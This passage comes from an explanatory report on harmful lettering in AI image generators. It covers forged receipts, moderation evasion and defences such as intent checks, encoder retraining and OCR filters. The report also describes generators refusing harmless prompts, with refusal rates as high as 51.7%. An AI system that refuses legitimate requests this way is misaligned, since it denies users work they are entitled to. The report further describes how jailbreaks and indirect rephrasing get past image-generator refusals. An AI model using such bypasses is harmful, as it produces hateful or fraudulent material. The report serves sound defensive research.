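A picture can also show how parts fit together, which is hard to describe in words. OpenAI's bioweapons expert judged some pictures potentially useful to a novice, although generated diagrams often contain errors. Mukhopadhyay did not consistently get highly detailed instructions. The detailed ones were mainly flowcharts about hacking and malware, which could help a beginner with either. But a flowchart is easy to write out as a list, so even these pictures may have added little to what a chat reply could contain.

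### Why chat success rates can't settle the question

Subtracting the attack success rate for chat from the rate for pictures does not give a reliable measure of the added risk, because the published evidence on chat models is too uneven.

UniSAFE found failure rates for harmful writing of 6.2% for GPT-5 and 36.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those models are now old, and the testers didn't keep revising requests until one worked. Deliberate attacks can succeed more often. Mukhopadhyay adapted a method that earlier researchers had used to get past the refusals of leading language models, so chat and image systems share at least one weakness.

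Defences for chat have improved as well. One defence, the constitutional classifier, checks a model's output against written safety principles. Mukhopadhyay describes these classifiers as relatively effective against prompt-based attacks, but reports that the *PAST2HARM* attack still exposed some weakness. None of this gives a success rate for GPT-6.2 Astra or Sol to compare with the 95% that Xie and colleagues reported for GPT-Image-2.

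A rate from a separate study of Astra wouldn't solve the problem, because the two studies would probably use different requests, judges and numbers of attempts. Attackers also tune their methods to the system they are attacking, so a method developed for image generators might do badly in chat, where a different method would succeed.

Even a perfectly matched pair of tests wouldn't allow simple subtraction. Let *a* be the share of requests that succeed in chat and *b* the share that succeed in pictures. The share that succeeds only in pictures is somewhere between

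max(0, *b* − *a*) and min(*b*, 1 − *a*)

If requests for harmful text succeed 50% of the time in both chat and pictures, subtracting one rate from the other gives an added risk of zero. That is correct if the same half of the requests succeeds in both. If the other half succeeds in pictures, every request can succeed in one format or the other, and image generation adds 50% of the requests. Researchers would have to publish the results for each request, not only the averages, to show which case is closer to the truth.

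### When the look is the point

The comparison with chat text is less useful for forgeries. A chat assistant can write the words of a hotel receipt, but an employee faking an expense still has no receipt to submit. The realistic alternatives to an image generator are photo-editing software and templates from the web.

The advantages of chat hardly matter for a forged receipt either, because it has only a few lines and nobody needs to search it or ask questions about it. The forger often knows the wording already and uses the generator for the logo, the layout and the creased paper. Ying and colleagues count fraudulent notices among the harms that concern them, but their rule that a picture is exactly as harmful as its text understates the harm of these notices, because much of it comes from their appearance.

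According to *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026), business data suggest that AI quickly became the most common way to fake receipts for expense claims, and before that people generally used templates from disreputable websites.

Business2Community's *AI-Generated Receipts Reshape Expense Fraud Controls* reports figures from AppZen, a company that sells expense-management software. AI-made receipts rose from none of the fakes AppZen flagged in March 2025 to 70.8%. OpenAI released GPT-4o image generation at the end of that month, which is consistent with the rise. AI-made fakes first outnumbered template-based ones in April 2026, and the data end in mid-May, so the 70.8% probably describes the most recent period rather than all 14 months.

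AppZen found 1,471 AI-made receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies. Together they claimed $148,143:

| | AI-made fakes |
|---|---|
| Average claim | About $100 |
| Median claim | $32 |
| Receipts per employee caught | About 2 |
| Total per company | About $850 |

For most of these companies, $850 over more than a year is a small loss. The low median claim suggests that people mostly fake small, routine expenses, which may not need close review. Claims with template-based fakes averaged $182. At OpenAI's example price, a picture costs less than a thousandth of the median claim, so the price won't discourage anyone.

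These figures cover only the fakes that AppZen caught. The share made with AI would be too high if AppZen's software detected AI-made pictures more easily than edited templates, and too low if it missed the most convincing AI-made receipts.

### More fraud, or the same fraud with new tools?

An AI share of 71% doesn't show whether the total amount of fraud has grown. Suppose a company used to catch 100 template-based fakes a year. If it now catches 29 template-based fakes and 71 AI-made ones, employees have only changed their tools. If it still catches 100 template-based fakes and 245 AI-made ones, fraud has more than tripled. The AI share is 71% in both cases. Business2Community similarly notes that the data describe a change in method and don't estimate how much fraud there is.

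A survey offers another view. In May 2026, Atomik Research asked 2,000 workers in the United States and Britain about expenses for Emburse, which also sells expense-management software. Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI* breaks down the 40% of American respondents who said that they had used AI to make a fake receipt:

- 19% had invented a purchase.
- 15% had raised the price of a real one.
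- 6% had replaced a lost receipt for a genuine purchase.

The last group may have broken company rules, but it didn't necessarily cost the employer anything, so the share who admitted to fraud is closer to 34%. In Britain, 29% of respondents said they had made a fake receipt with AI, according to Business2Community.

These numbers are surprisingly high. If the 174 companies in AppZen's data had 500 employees each, the 745 people caught would make up less than 1% of the workforce. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey covers anything people say they have done, while AppZen counts people whose receipts it flagged, and most fakes may go unnoticed. But Emburse sells a remedy for this kind of fraud, so the 40% figure is only a rough indication until someone without a commercial interest repeats the survey.

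The same survey contains a hint that AI has partly replaced older methods. About 27% of American respondents said they had passed off personal purchases as business expenses because of their finances, which Emburse calls a slight increase of 3% since a similar survey in 2024. This figure might have risen faster if AI had led to a lot of new cheating. But this is weak evidence, because an employee with a real receipt for a personal purchase doesn't need a fake one.

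New tools can still make fraud worse even if the total amount of fraud doesn't change much. Older fake receipts often had mismatched fonts or visibly altered totals, which a manager could notice. Current generators produce plausible items, prices and paper textures for people who have never used photo-editing software. As a result, a picture of a receipt is becoming poor evidence of a purchase, even when it is genuine.

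### Front pages, notices and hateful posters

Good figures are harder to find for other kinds of documents. Mukhopadhyay got generators to produce fake news articles, forged financial documents, fraudulent lottery letters and hateful letters. These tests show what the systems could produce in spring 2026, not how often people use them this way.

Of the 100 requests in that benchmark, 13 concerned disinformation, 11 hate speech and 10 financial fraud. The visual form could matter for many of these.

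A fake front page uses a newspaper's reputation, which can make a false claim seem as if an editor had checked it. A fake notice from a landlord or a court can make a person pay money or leave home before checking whether it is real. Both depend on the reader believing that the document came from somebody else, and typed text in a chat window doesn't give that impression.

A hateful poster can frighten the people it targets without deceiving anyone, even when they know who made it. The picture mainly draws attention, since a slogan in large letters over a striking image is easier to notice than a sentence in a post, and anyone can print it and put it on a wall. Sometimes the picture also supplies part of the meaning, as in the classmate poster.

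Free design software could already produce a poster like this, so the added risk comes more from speed and quantity. A person can make fifty versions in an afternoon, each naming a different neighbour. No one knows how often people do this, and it can't be estimated from the receipt data. Employers use software to detect fake receipts, and a company publishes the totals, but nobody keeps a similar count of posters on lamp posts.

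OpenAI treats abusive posters as a foreseeable problem. Its developer guide uses a request for a poster that humiliates a colleague with insulting captions as its example of a blocked request. Developers can see the broad reason for a block and whether it came from a check on the request or on the result. The guide's sample reasons are harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Fraud isn't among them, but they are only examples.

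Forged receipts are harder to filter than abusive posters, because the generator can't check whether a user who requests a hotel receipt stayed at the hotel. A teacher preparing a bookkeeping lesson might ask for the same picture.

### On social platforms

Ying and colleagues argue that harmful text in a picture can get past text-based moderation after it leaves the generator. This must be true of any platform that checks only the words people type, because a hateful poster shared without a caption includes no typed words to check.

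It is less clear how much putting text in a picture helps people evade moderation on large platforms, which can extract the words before checking them. Ying and colleagues tested generators and the filters around them, not social networks, so their results don't show how often a platform would remove such a post. Altered lettering can defeat OCR filters, but strangers have to be able to read a poster at a glance, which limits how much its author can alter the lettering.

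Platforms can use some information that image generators don't have, such as the caption, the replies, the account's earlier posts and reports from other users. They can also recognise a picture they have removed before, although this works less well when somebody generates a new version for each post. But a generator's filter can stop a picture before anyone sees it, while a platform may act only after thousands of people have seen it.

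A platform could test whether its moderation system misses harmful text more often in pictures than in typed posts, without publishing anything harmful. Its staff could take typed posts that moderators had already removed, turn the same words into pictures, and run both versions through the system internally. If the system flagged 90% of the typed posts and 60% of the pictures, putting the words in a picture would have lowered the detection rate by 30 percentage points. Staff could then compare pictures of plain lettering with AI-generated posters to see whether using a generator makes any further difference. Repeating the test with harmless posts would show whether the system also wrongly blocks pictures more often than typed posts.

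Forged documents may never appear on social platforms. A fake expense receipt goes to a manager or an accounts department, and a fake notice can arrive by email or through a letterbox. No content moderator sees either one, so the recipient has to spot the forgery.

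## What reduces the risk, and at what cost?

The best defence for a company that runs its own service is probably to check the words both before the generator draws them and in the finished picture. Each check takes time and blocks some harmless requests. Li and colleagues sort defences by whether they act on the input, inside the model or on the output. Only changes inside the model stay with an open-weight generator after somebody downloads it. In published tests, these changes either damaged ordinary lettering or depended on somebody spotting the harmful words first.

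### Checking what a request is for

Ying and colleagues designed an intent check to stop their own attack. Before the generator runs, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, examines the prompt and works out what text would appear in the picture, even if the prompt contains no prohibited words. It gives a short reason and a verdict, and a verdict of "malicious" stops the request. Its instructions allow ordinary lettering, such as an "Open" sign on a shop. The check typically takes less than two seconds.

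| Type of prompt | Tested | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests for harmful text | 100 | 64 |
| Requests for harmful scenes | 100 | 78 |
| Harmless photo captions | 100 | 3 |
| Harmless exam questions | 100 | 1 |

Catching 64 of 100 is far better than Llama Guard 2 did against the same attack, but it may overstate how well the check would work in practice. Ying and colleagues don't report revising the disguised requests to get past this check, as a determined attacker would. But some of the 36 requests that got through might not have produced harmful text anyway.

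The harmless prompts were also easy. The captions describe everyday photographs, and the exam questions aren't requests for pictures. Neither group tests how a check for harmful writing handles harmless signs, posters and letters, which it is most likely to block by mistake.

### Why most blocked requests would be harmless

The check blocked 4 of 200 harmless prompts, or 2%. As with the Q16 filter, false alarms would far outnumber correct blocks if harmful requests are rare. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful requests that the check catches, and *f* its false positive rate. The share of blocked requests that are really harmful is

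*hs* / (*hs* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, this gives

0.001 × 0.64 / (0.001 × 0.64 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. Out of a million requests, the check would block 640 harmful ones and about 20,000 harmless ones. If one request in 100 were harmful, the share would rise to 24%. The companies don't publish the real figure, and 200 harmless prompts are too few to measure the false positive rate well. It could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%, which would make the share of blocked requests that are harmful anything from 7% down to 1%.

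At a rate of one harmful request in 1,000, the check blocks about 31 harmless requests for every harmful one. This trade-off is worthwhile only if letting a harmful request through is at least 31 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Most people would accept the trade-off for instructions that could help make a biological weapon, but not for a rude slogan. A company therefore has good reason to set stricter thresholds for some subjects than for others.

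The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1,560 harmless requests for half the blocked requests to be harmful. Showing that a check is this accurate would take a test on roughly 4,700 harmless requests without any false positives.

A cheaper improvement is to send blocked requests to a second, slower check, which would run on only about 2% of all requests. Suppose it confirms 90% of the harmful requests and clears 95% of the harmless ones. Of the million requests, 576 harmful and about 1,000 harmless ones would stay blocked, so the harmful share of blocked requests would rise from 3% to 37%. The improvement would be smaller if both checks tended to wrongly block the same harmless prompts.

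### Judging the words before drawing them

An intent check has to predict what text the image will contain. If the system already has the exact wording, an ordinary text classifier can apply the same rules to it as to a chat reply.

Text that the user wants copied into the image is already in the request, so it can be checked before the image is made. Text that the system composes can also be checked beforehand if a chat model writes it out in full for a separate image tool. But the chat model may pass on only a topic, such as a notice about parking, and leave the wording to the image generator. There may then be no draft to check, and the same is true when a native image generator composes the words while drawing.

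A company could require its chat model to draft every word that should appear in an image. A text filter would check the draft, and the generator would receive only the approved wording. The generator would then copy text instead of composing it, which the best generators now do with few errors. This would add a writing step to every request for a poster or diagram and might make the results less inventive.

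The generator might not follow the draft, though. In one benchmark of scientific figures, about half the text that GPT Image 2 drew was in neither the prompt nor the original figure. The company could use OCR to compare the finished picture with the draft and look more closely at any large difference. Writing that OCR couldn't read would then count as a mismatch, instead of passing because the text classifier received no text to check. This still needs testing, since decorative lettering could cause many false alarms.

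Even a perfect draft check would let through most forged receipts, because their wording is ordinary.

### Training models to refuse image requests

Companies can also train the model to refuse harmful image requests as it refuses harmful questions in chat. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), models that handle several kinds of input usually inherit their refusals from the language model inside them, with little extra safety training. This extra training is limited partly because unsafe examples with pictures are much harder to collect than unsafe text.

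That paper is about pictures users supply, but the shortage should matter less for pictures users request. The refusal training that Aerni and colleagues gave Janus-Pro used only written requests and written replies. A company could take the harmful requests it already uses to train its chat model and turn each into a request for a poster, a letter or a diagram. It would also need harmless requests in the same formats, or the model might learn to refuse posters in general.

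Some generators already refuse many more requests than others. Xu, Wang and Zhu tested four of them in *Question, Then Affirm* (November 2026), using two sets of 100 requests. The first set was requests for a hateful statement on a sign. The second came from 1,400 prompts by Liu, Lai and colleagues that combine harmless words with a harmless scene to create a harmful meaning. The table shows how often each generator returned a picture.

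| Generator | Hateful statement on a sign | Harmful only in combination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 6% | 78% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 19% | 98% |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 53% | 95% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 97% | 95% |

The rates for openly hateful signs range from 6% to 97%, which suggests that some companies could improve a great deal with methods their competitors already use. The second column is less encouraging, because even GPT-Image-2 returned most of those pictures. The rates count every picture returned, including some that may not have conveyed the harmful meaning.

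Refusals also varied from one attempt to the next. Xu and colleagues collected 300 further requests for which GPT-Image-2 had returned no picture. The model returned pictures for 16% of them when they resent the requests unchanged, and for 43% when they presented the same messages less directly. Nearly all the pictures from the less direct requests still endorsed the original claim. Xu and colleagues conclude that safeguards should assess the completed message instead of its separate elements. Refusal training should therefore include many ways of presenting the same message.

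Xu and colleagues couldn't inspect GPT-Image-2, so they looked for a similar weakness in Qwen3.5-VL-27B, an open-weight model, using only text. They found 13 cases in which it refused a direct statement but not a less direct version with the same meaning. When they replaced part of the model's internal state for the less direct version with the state produced by the direct statement, it refused 12 of the 13. A fixed correction based on the difference between these states also restored refusals on new examples, but it made the model refuse some harmless requests too. The experiment shows that such a correction is possible in one language model, but turning it into a working defence for an image generator would take more work.

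### Retraining the text encoder

In February 2025, Kumar and colleagues retrained the text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 to try to make it draw a harmless word when the user asks for an offensive one. GPT-4 supplied a similar-looking harmless substitute for each offensive word, such as "stuff bag" for "scumbag".

Let *x* be a prompt with an offensive word and *x*′ the same prompt with its harmless partner. *M* is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and *M*̂ is the copy in training. The training increases the cosine similarity

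cos(*M*̂(*x*), *M*(*x*′))

so that the new encoder's output for the offensive prompt comes to resemble the original encoder's output for the harmless one.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with ToxicBench, their benchmark for offensive words in generated pictures. They trained on 337 words and tested on 100 others, so memorising individual words couldn't explain a good result. OCR software then compared the writing in the pictures with the requested words:

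| Measure | Harmless words, before and after | Offensive words, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Character overlap (F1 score) | 90% → 60% | 93% → 69% |
| Edit distance, all text in the picture | 2.30 → 6.95 | 1.40 → 5.96 |
| Edit distance, closest stretch of text | 1.70 → 2.45 | 1.00 → 3.05 |

Edit distance is the number of characters one would have to add, remove or change to turn the generated text into the requested word. The last row uses only the stretch of text closest to that word, because generators often add other writing. A good defence would make offensive words much less accurate without affecting harmless ones.

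Kumar and colleagues say that their method reduced the model's ability to draw offensive text more than twice as much as its ability to draw harmless text. Only the last row of their table supports this, with increases of 2.05 for offensive text and 0.75 for harmless text. But character overlap fell more for harmless words (30 points) than for offensive ones (about 23 points).

Character overlap somewhat understates the method's success. If the generator replaced "scumbag" with a perfectly spelled "stuff bag", the two would still share five letters and score 67%, ignoring spaces and letter order. The 69% for offensive words may therefore include many successful replacements. But the fall to 60% for harmless words still counts against the method, because the model was supposed to draw those words as before.

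The search for good training settings shows the same trade-off. In one set of 13 trials, every setting that brought the overlap for offensive words below 90% also brought the overlap for harmless words down to 65% or less, a loss that would be noticeable to someone who wanted a readable shop sign.

Two older methods were even less selective. AURA, which weakens parts of a model associated with toxic text, increased the closest-stretch distance by 2.20 for harmless words and 2.56 for offensive ones. Safe-CLIP, another way of retraining the encoder, increased it by about 2.8 for both.

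Retraining an encoder seems to work better against harmful scenes than against harmful lettering. *SafeText* (2025) reports that retraining can prevent harmful images without reducing the quality of images made from safe prompts. Harmless lettering is probably harder to preserve, because a small change that wouldn't spoil a picture of a beach can leave a word misspelled.

The method suits diffusion models whose developers can retrain the text encoder. A generator with a different encoder would need new training. Kumar and colleagues left out T5, the third encoder that Stable Diffusion 3 normally has. They say the method doesn't directly apply to newer autoregressive generators, which build a picture by repeated prediction. GPT-4o's image generator may be one of these. The method also targets offensive words copied from the prompt, so it offers little protection against a page of harmful instructions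 in polite language.

### Replacing the words inside the model

A more selective approach is to change only the parts of the model that control lettering. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, looked for these parts in the attention layers, which connect the prompt to the picture. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies the encoded prompt *e* by two learned matrices:

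*K* = *eW*ᴷ and *V* = *eW*ⱽ

The keys, *K*, help determine which parts of the prompt affect each part of the picture, and the values, *V*, carry the information itself. To find the layers that control lettering, the team did the following:

1. They wrote two prompts that differed only in the word on a sign.
2. They ran the model on the second prompt and saved the keys and values from each layer.
3. They generated a picture from the first prompt but used the saved keys and values in one layer.
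4. They checked whether the sign now showed the second word while the rest of the scene stayed the same.

The words in an image depended strongly on only 3 of 70 layers in SDXL, 1 of 22 in DeepFloyd IF and 1 of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3. These layers contained less than 1% of each model's parameters.

To block an offensive word, the system first has to find it in the prompt and write a harmless version. It then gives the harmless version to the lettering layers and the original prompt to all the others. Staniszewski and colleagues tested this on 400 prompts that each contained a harmful word. They compared it with three alternatives: giving the harmless version to the whole model, using a "negative prompt" that lists what to leave out, and Safe Diffusion, which steers the drawing process away from inappropriate content. A classifier scored the text that OCR found in the pictures from 0 to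 1 for toxicity:

| Method | SDXL | DeepFloyd IF | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless version in lettering layers only | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Harmless version in whole model | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Negative prompt | 0.052 | 0.250 | 0.407 |
| Safe Diffusion | 0.222 | 0.555 | 0.571 |

The first two rows give the same scores for DeepFloyd IF and Stable Diffusion 3, which could be a copying error. Such an error would hardly affect the conclusion, because the difference from the other methods is so large. Negative prompts and Safe Diffusion often left the offensive words in place, especially in the two models that spell better.

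Rewriting the whole prompt removed slightly more toxic text than the new method, which changes only a few layers. But the new method keeps the rest of the picture closer to what the user asked for. In Stable Diffusion 3, its pictures had an average squared difference from the originals of 73, compared with 99 for the rewritten prompt. Users who never see the original may not care, although Staniszewski and colleagues argue that preserving its other features, such as its emotional tone, still matters.

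Both methods depend on finding the harmful words in the prompt. A company that has found them could refuse the request, and changing the layers is a gentler alternative. It doesn't help with composed text if the prompt contains no words to replace. Staniszewski and colleagues call it cost-free because drawing the image takes no extra computation, but finding and rewriting the words does.

FLUX has the same kind of attention layers as Stable Diffusion 3, so the method may work there too. It may also work on newer diffusion models such as FLUX-2-dev, but researchers would first have to find out whether a few layers control their lettering. Only the companies behind commercial native generators can check this for their own models.

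### Reading the finished picture

An OCR filter can miss unusual lettering, so a company could also check the finished picture with a vision-language model. The second check helps less if the two filters tend to miss the same pictures.

Suppose OCR with a text classifier misses 9% of harmful pages, as it did in the test by Xie and colleagues, and a vision-language model misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss

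0.09 × 0.10 = 0.009

or 0.9% of the pages. If every page that the OCR filter misses also gets past the vision-language model, the figure is 9%, and the second filter adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it is about 5%.

A vision-language model and EasyOCR may make different errors. Staniszewski and colleagues noticed that OCR systems built on multimodal models tend to guess words from the scene, even when the words aren't there. They used EasyOCR because they wanted a program that relied only on the writing. A vision-language model might therefore read a misspelled "menu" on a café board as "menu", while EasyOCR returns the misspelling. But both can fail on tiny or blurred text, and two classifiers trained on similar examples may overlook the same kinds of harm.

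Combining filters can also increase false alarms. If one filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pictures and the other 2%, and either can block a picture on its own, together they wrongly block between 2% and 3%.

The check also makes users wait longer, because it can only run after the image is generated. If it blocks the image, the company has paid for an image that nobody sees. To save money, a company could run a fast detector that finds writing without reading it, then use OCR on the images that contain any. Only images with suspicious words, or with writing that OCR couldn't read, would go to the slower vision-language model. If 300,000 of a million images contained writing and 5% of those needed the slower model, it would check 15,000 images instead of a million.

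This saving means missing pictures like the classmate poster, which would never reach the slower model because their words are harmless. A company that wants to catch them has to run that model on more pictures.

As an alternative to blocking the whole image, Kumar and colleagues also discuss blurring or covering the offensive words, which would let the user keep the rest of the picture. The filter would then have to find every offensive word, including misspelled ones.

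### Who gets blocked by mistake?

Overblocking was already common in older image generators. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems with harmless prompts that looked risky, such as one for a Minecraft tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks, and with harmful versions of those prompts. In the last column, a response counts as safe if the system refused or returned a harmless picture.

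| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.898). For example, the ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3 scored 15 points higher on safe responses than the API version, but it refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts.

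Better checks can both reduce refusals of harmless prompts and increase safe responses to harmful ones. DALL·E 3 in the API did better than Imagen 3 on both measures. Some refusals had no safety benefit. The ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3 refused 74% of harmless prompts about illegal activities, but only 67% of harmful ones.

Cheng and colleagues chose prompts that were likely to cause mistakes, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer refusals. The systems they tested are also old, and the test wasn't specifically about writing in images.

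The same words can be harmful in one image and useful in another. A history worksheet may need to show a racist shop sign from the 1930s, and a bank may want a poster with a sample scam message to help customers recognise one. Protest signs and museum panels often quote the people they criticise. An OCR filter ignores the setting, so it can easily block all of these. A vision-language model can take the setting into account, but a person who wants the harmful text can ask for it inside a worksheet.

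Judging an image by how useful it would be to someone with bad intentions is often better than checking it for alarming words. A safety poster can list the symptoms of poisoning without explaining how to poison anyone, and a forged court notice may contain no alarming words. Companies could measure overblocking by testing their filters on harmless posters, quotations and lessons, and could publish the results alongside their bypass rates.

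Rewriting a request can prevent some wrong refusals, but it may change what the user asked for. Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless prompts that seemed to involve illegal activities. Refusals by the ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3 fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. This is a serious problem for quotations, which must be exact. For copied text, the system could draw a poster with a blank space where the user can add the words.

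### What remains for open-weight models

Swapping words in the lettering layers is as easy to switch off at home as an outside filter.

A retrained text encoder comes with the download, and it would stop some people from producing offensive words by accident or with little effort. But if the developer has already published the original encoder, a user can put it back. Further training can also undo changes to a model. Staniszewski and colleagues improved SDXL's spelling by training only its three lettering layers, on about 74,000 pictures. Their aim was to make the model more useful, but their result suggests that restoring a weakened ability to draw text may not take much work.

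Developers have the most control before the first release. They can remove harmful documents from the training images, test the model with its outside filters switched off, and decide whether to publish the weights. Removing harmful documents won't stop a generator from copying harmful text it is given, because a generator that can spell ordinary words can usually spell harmful ones too. A generator that couldn't draw long passages would be safer in this respect, but it would be useless for menus, worksheets and most other documents.

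After release, filters on hosting websites can still stop people who lack the hardware or skill to run the model themselves.
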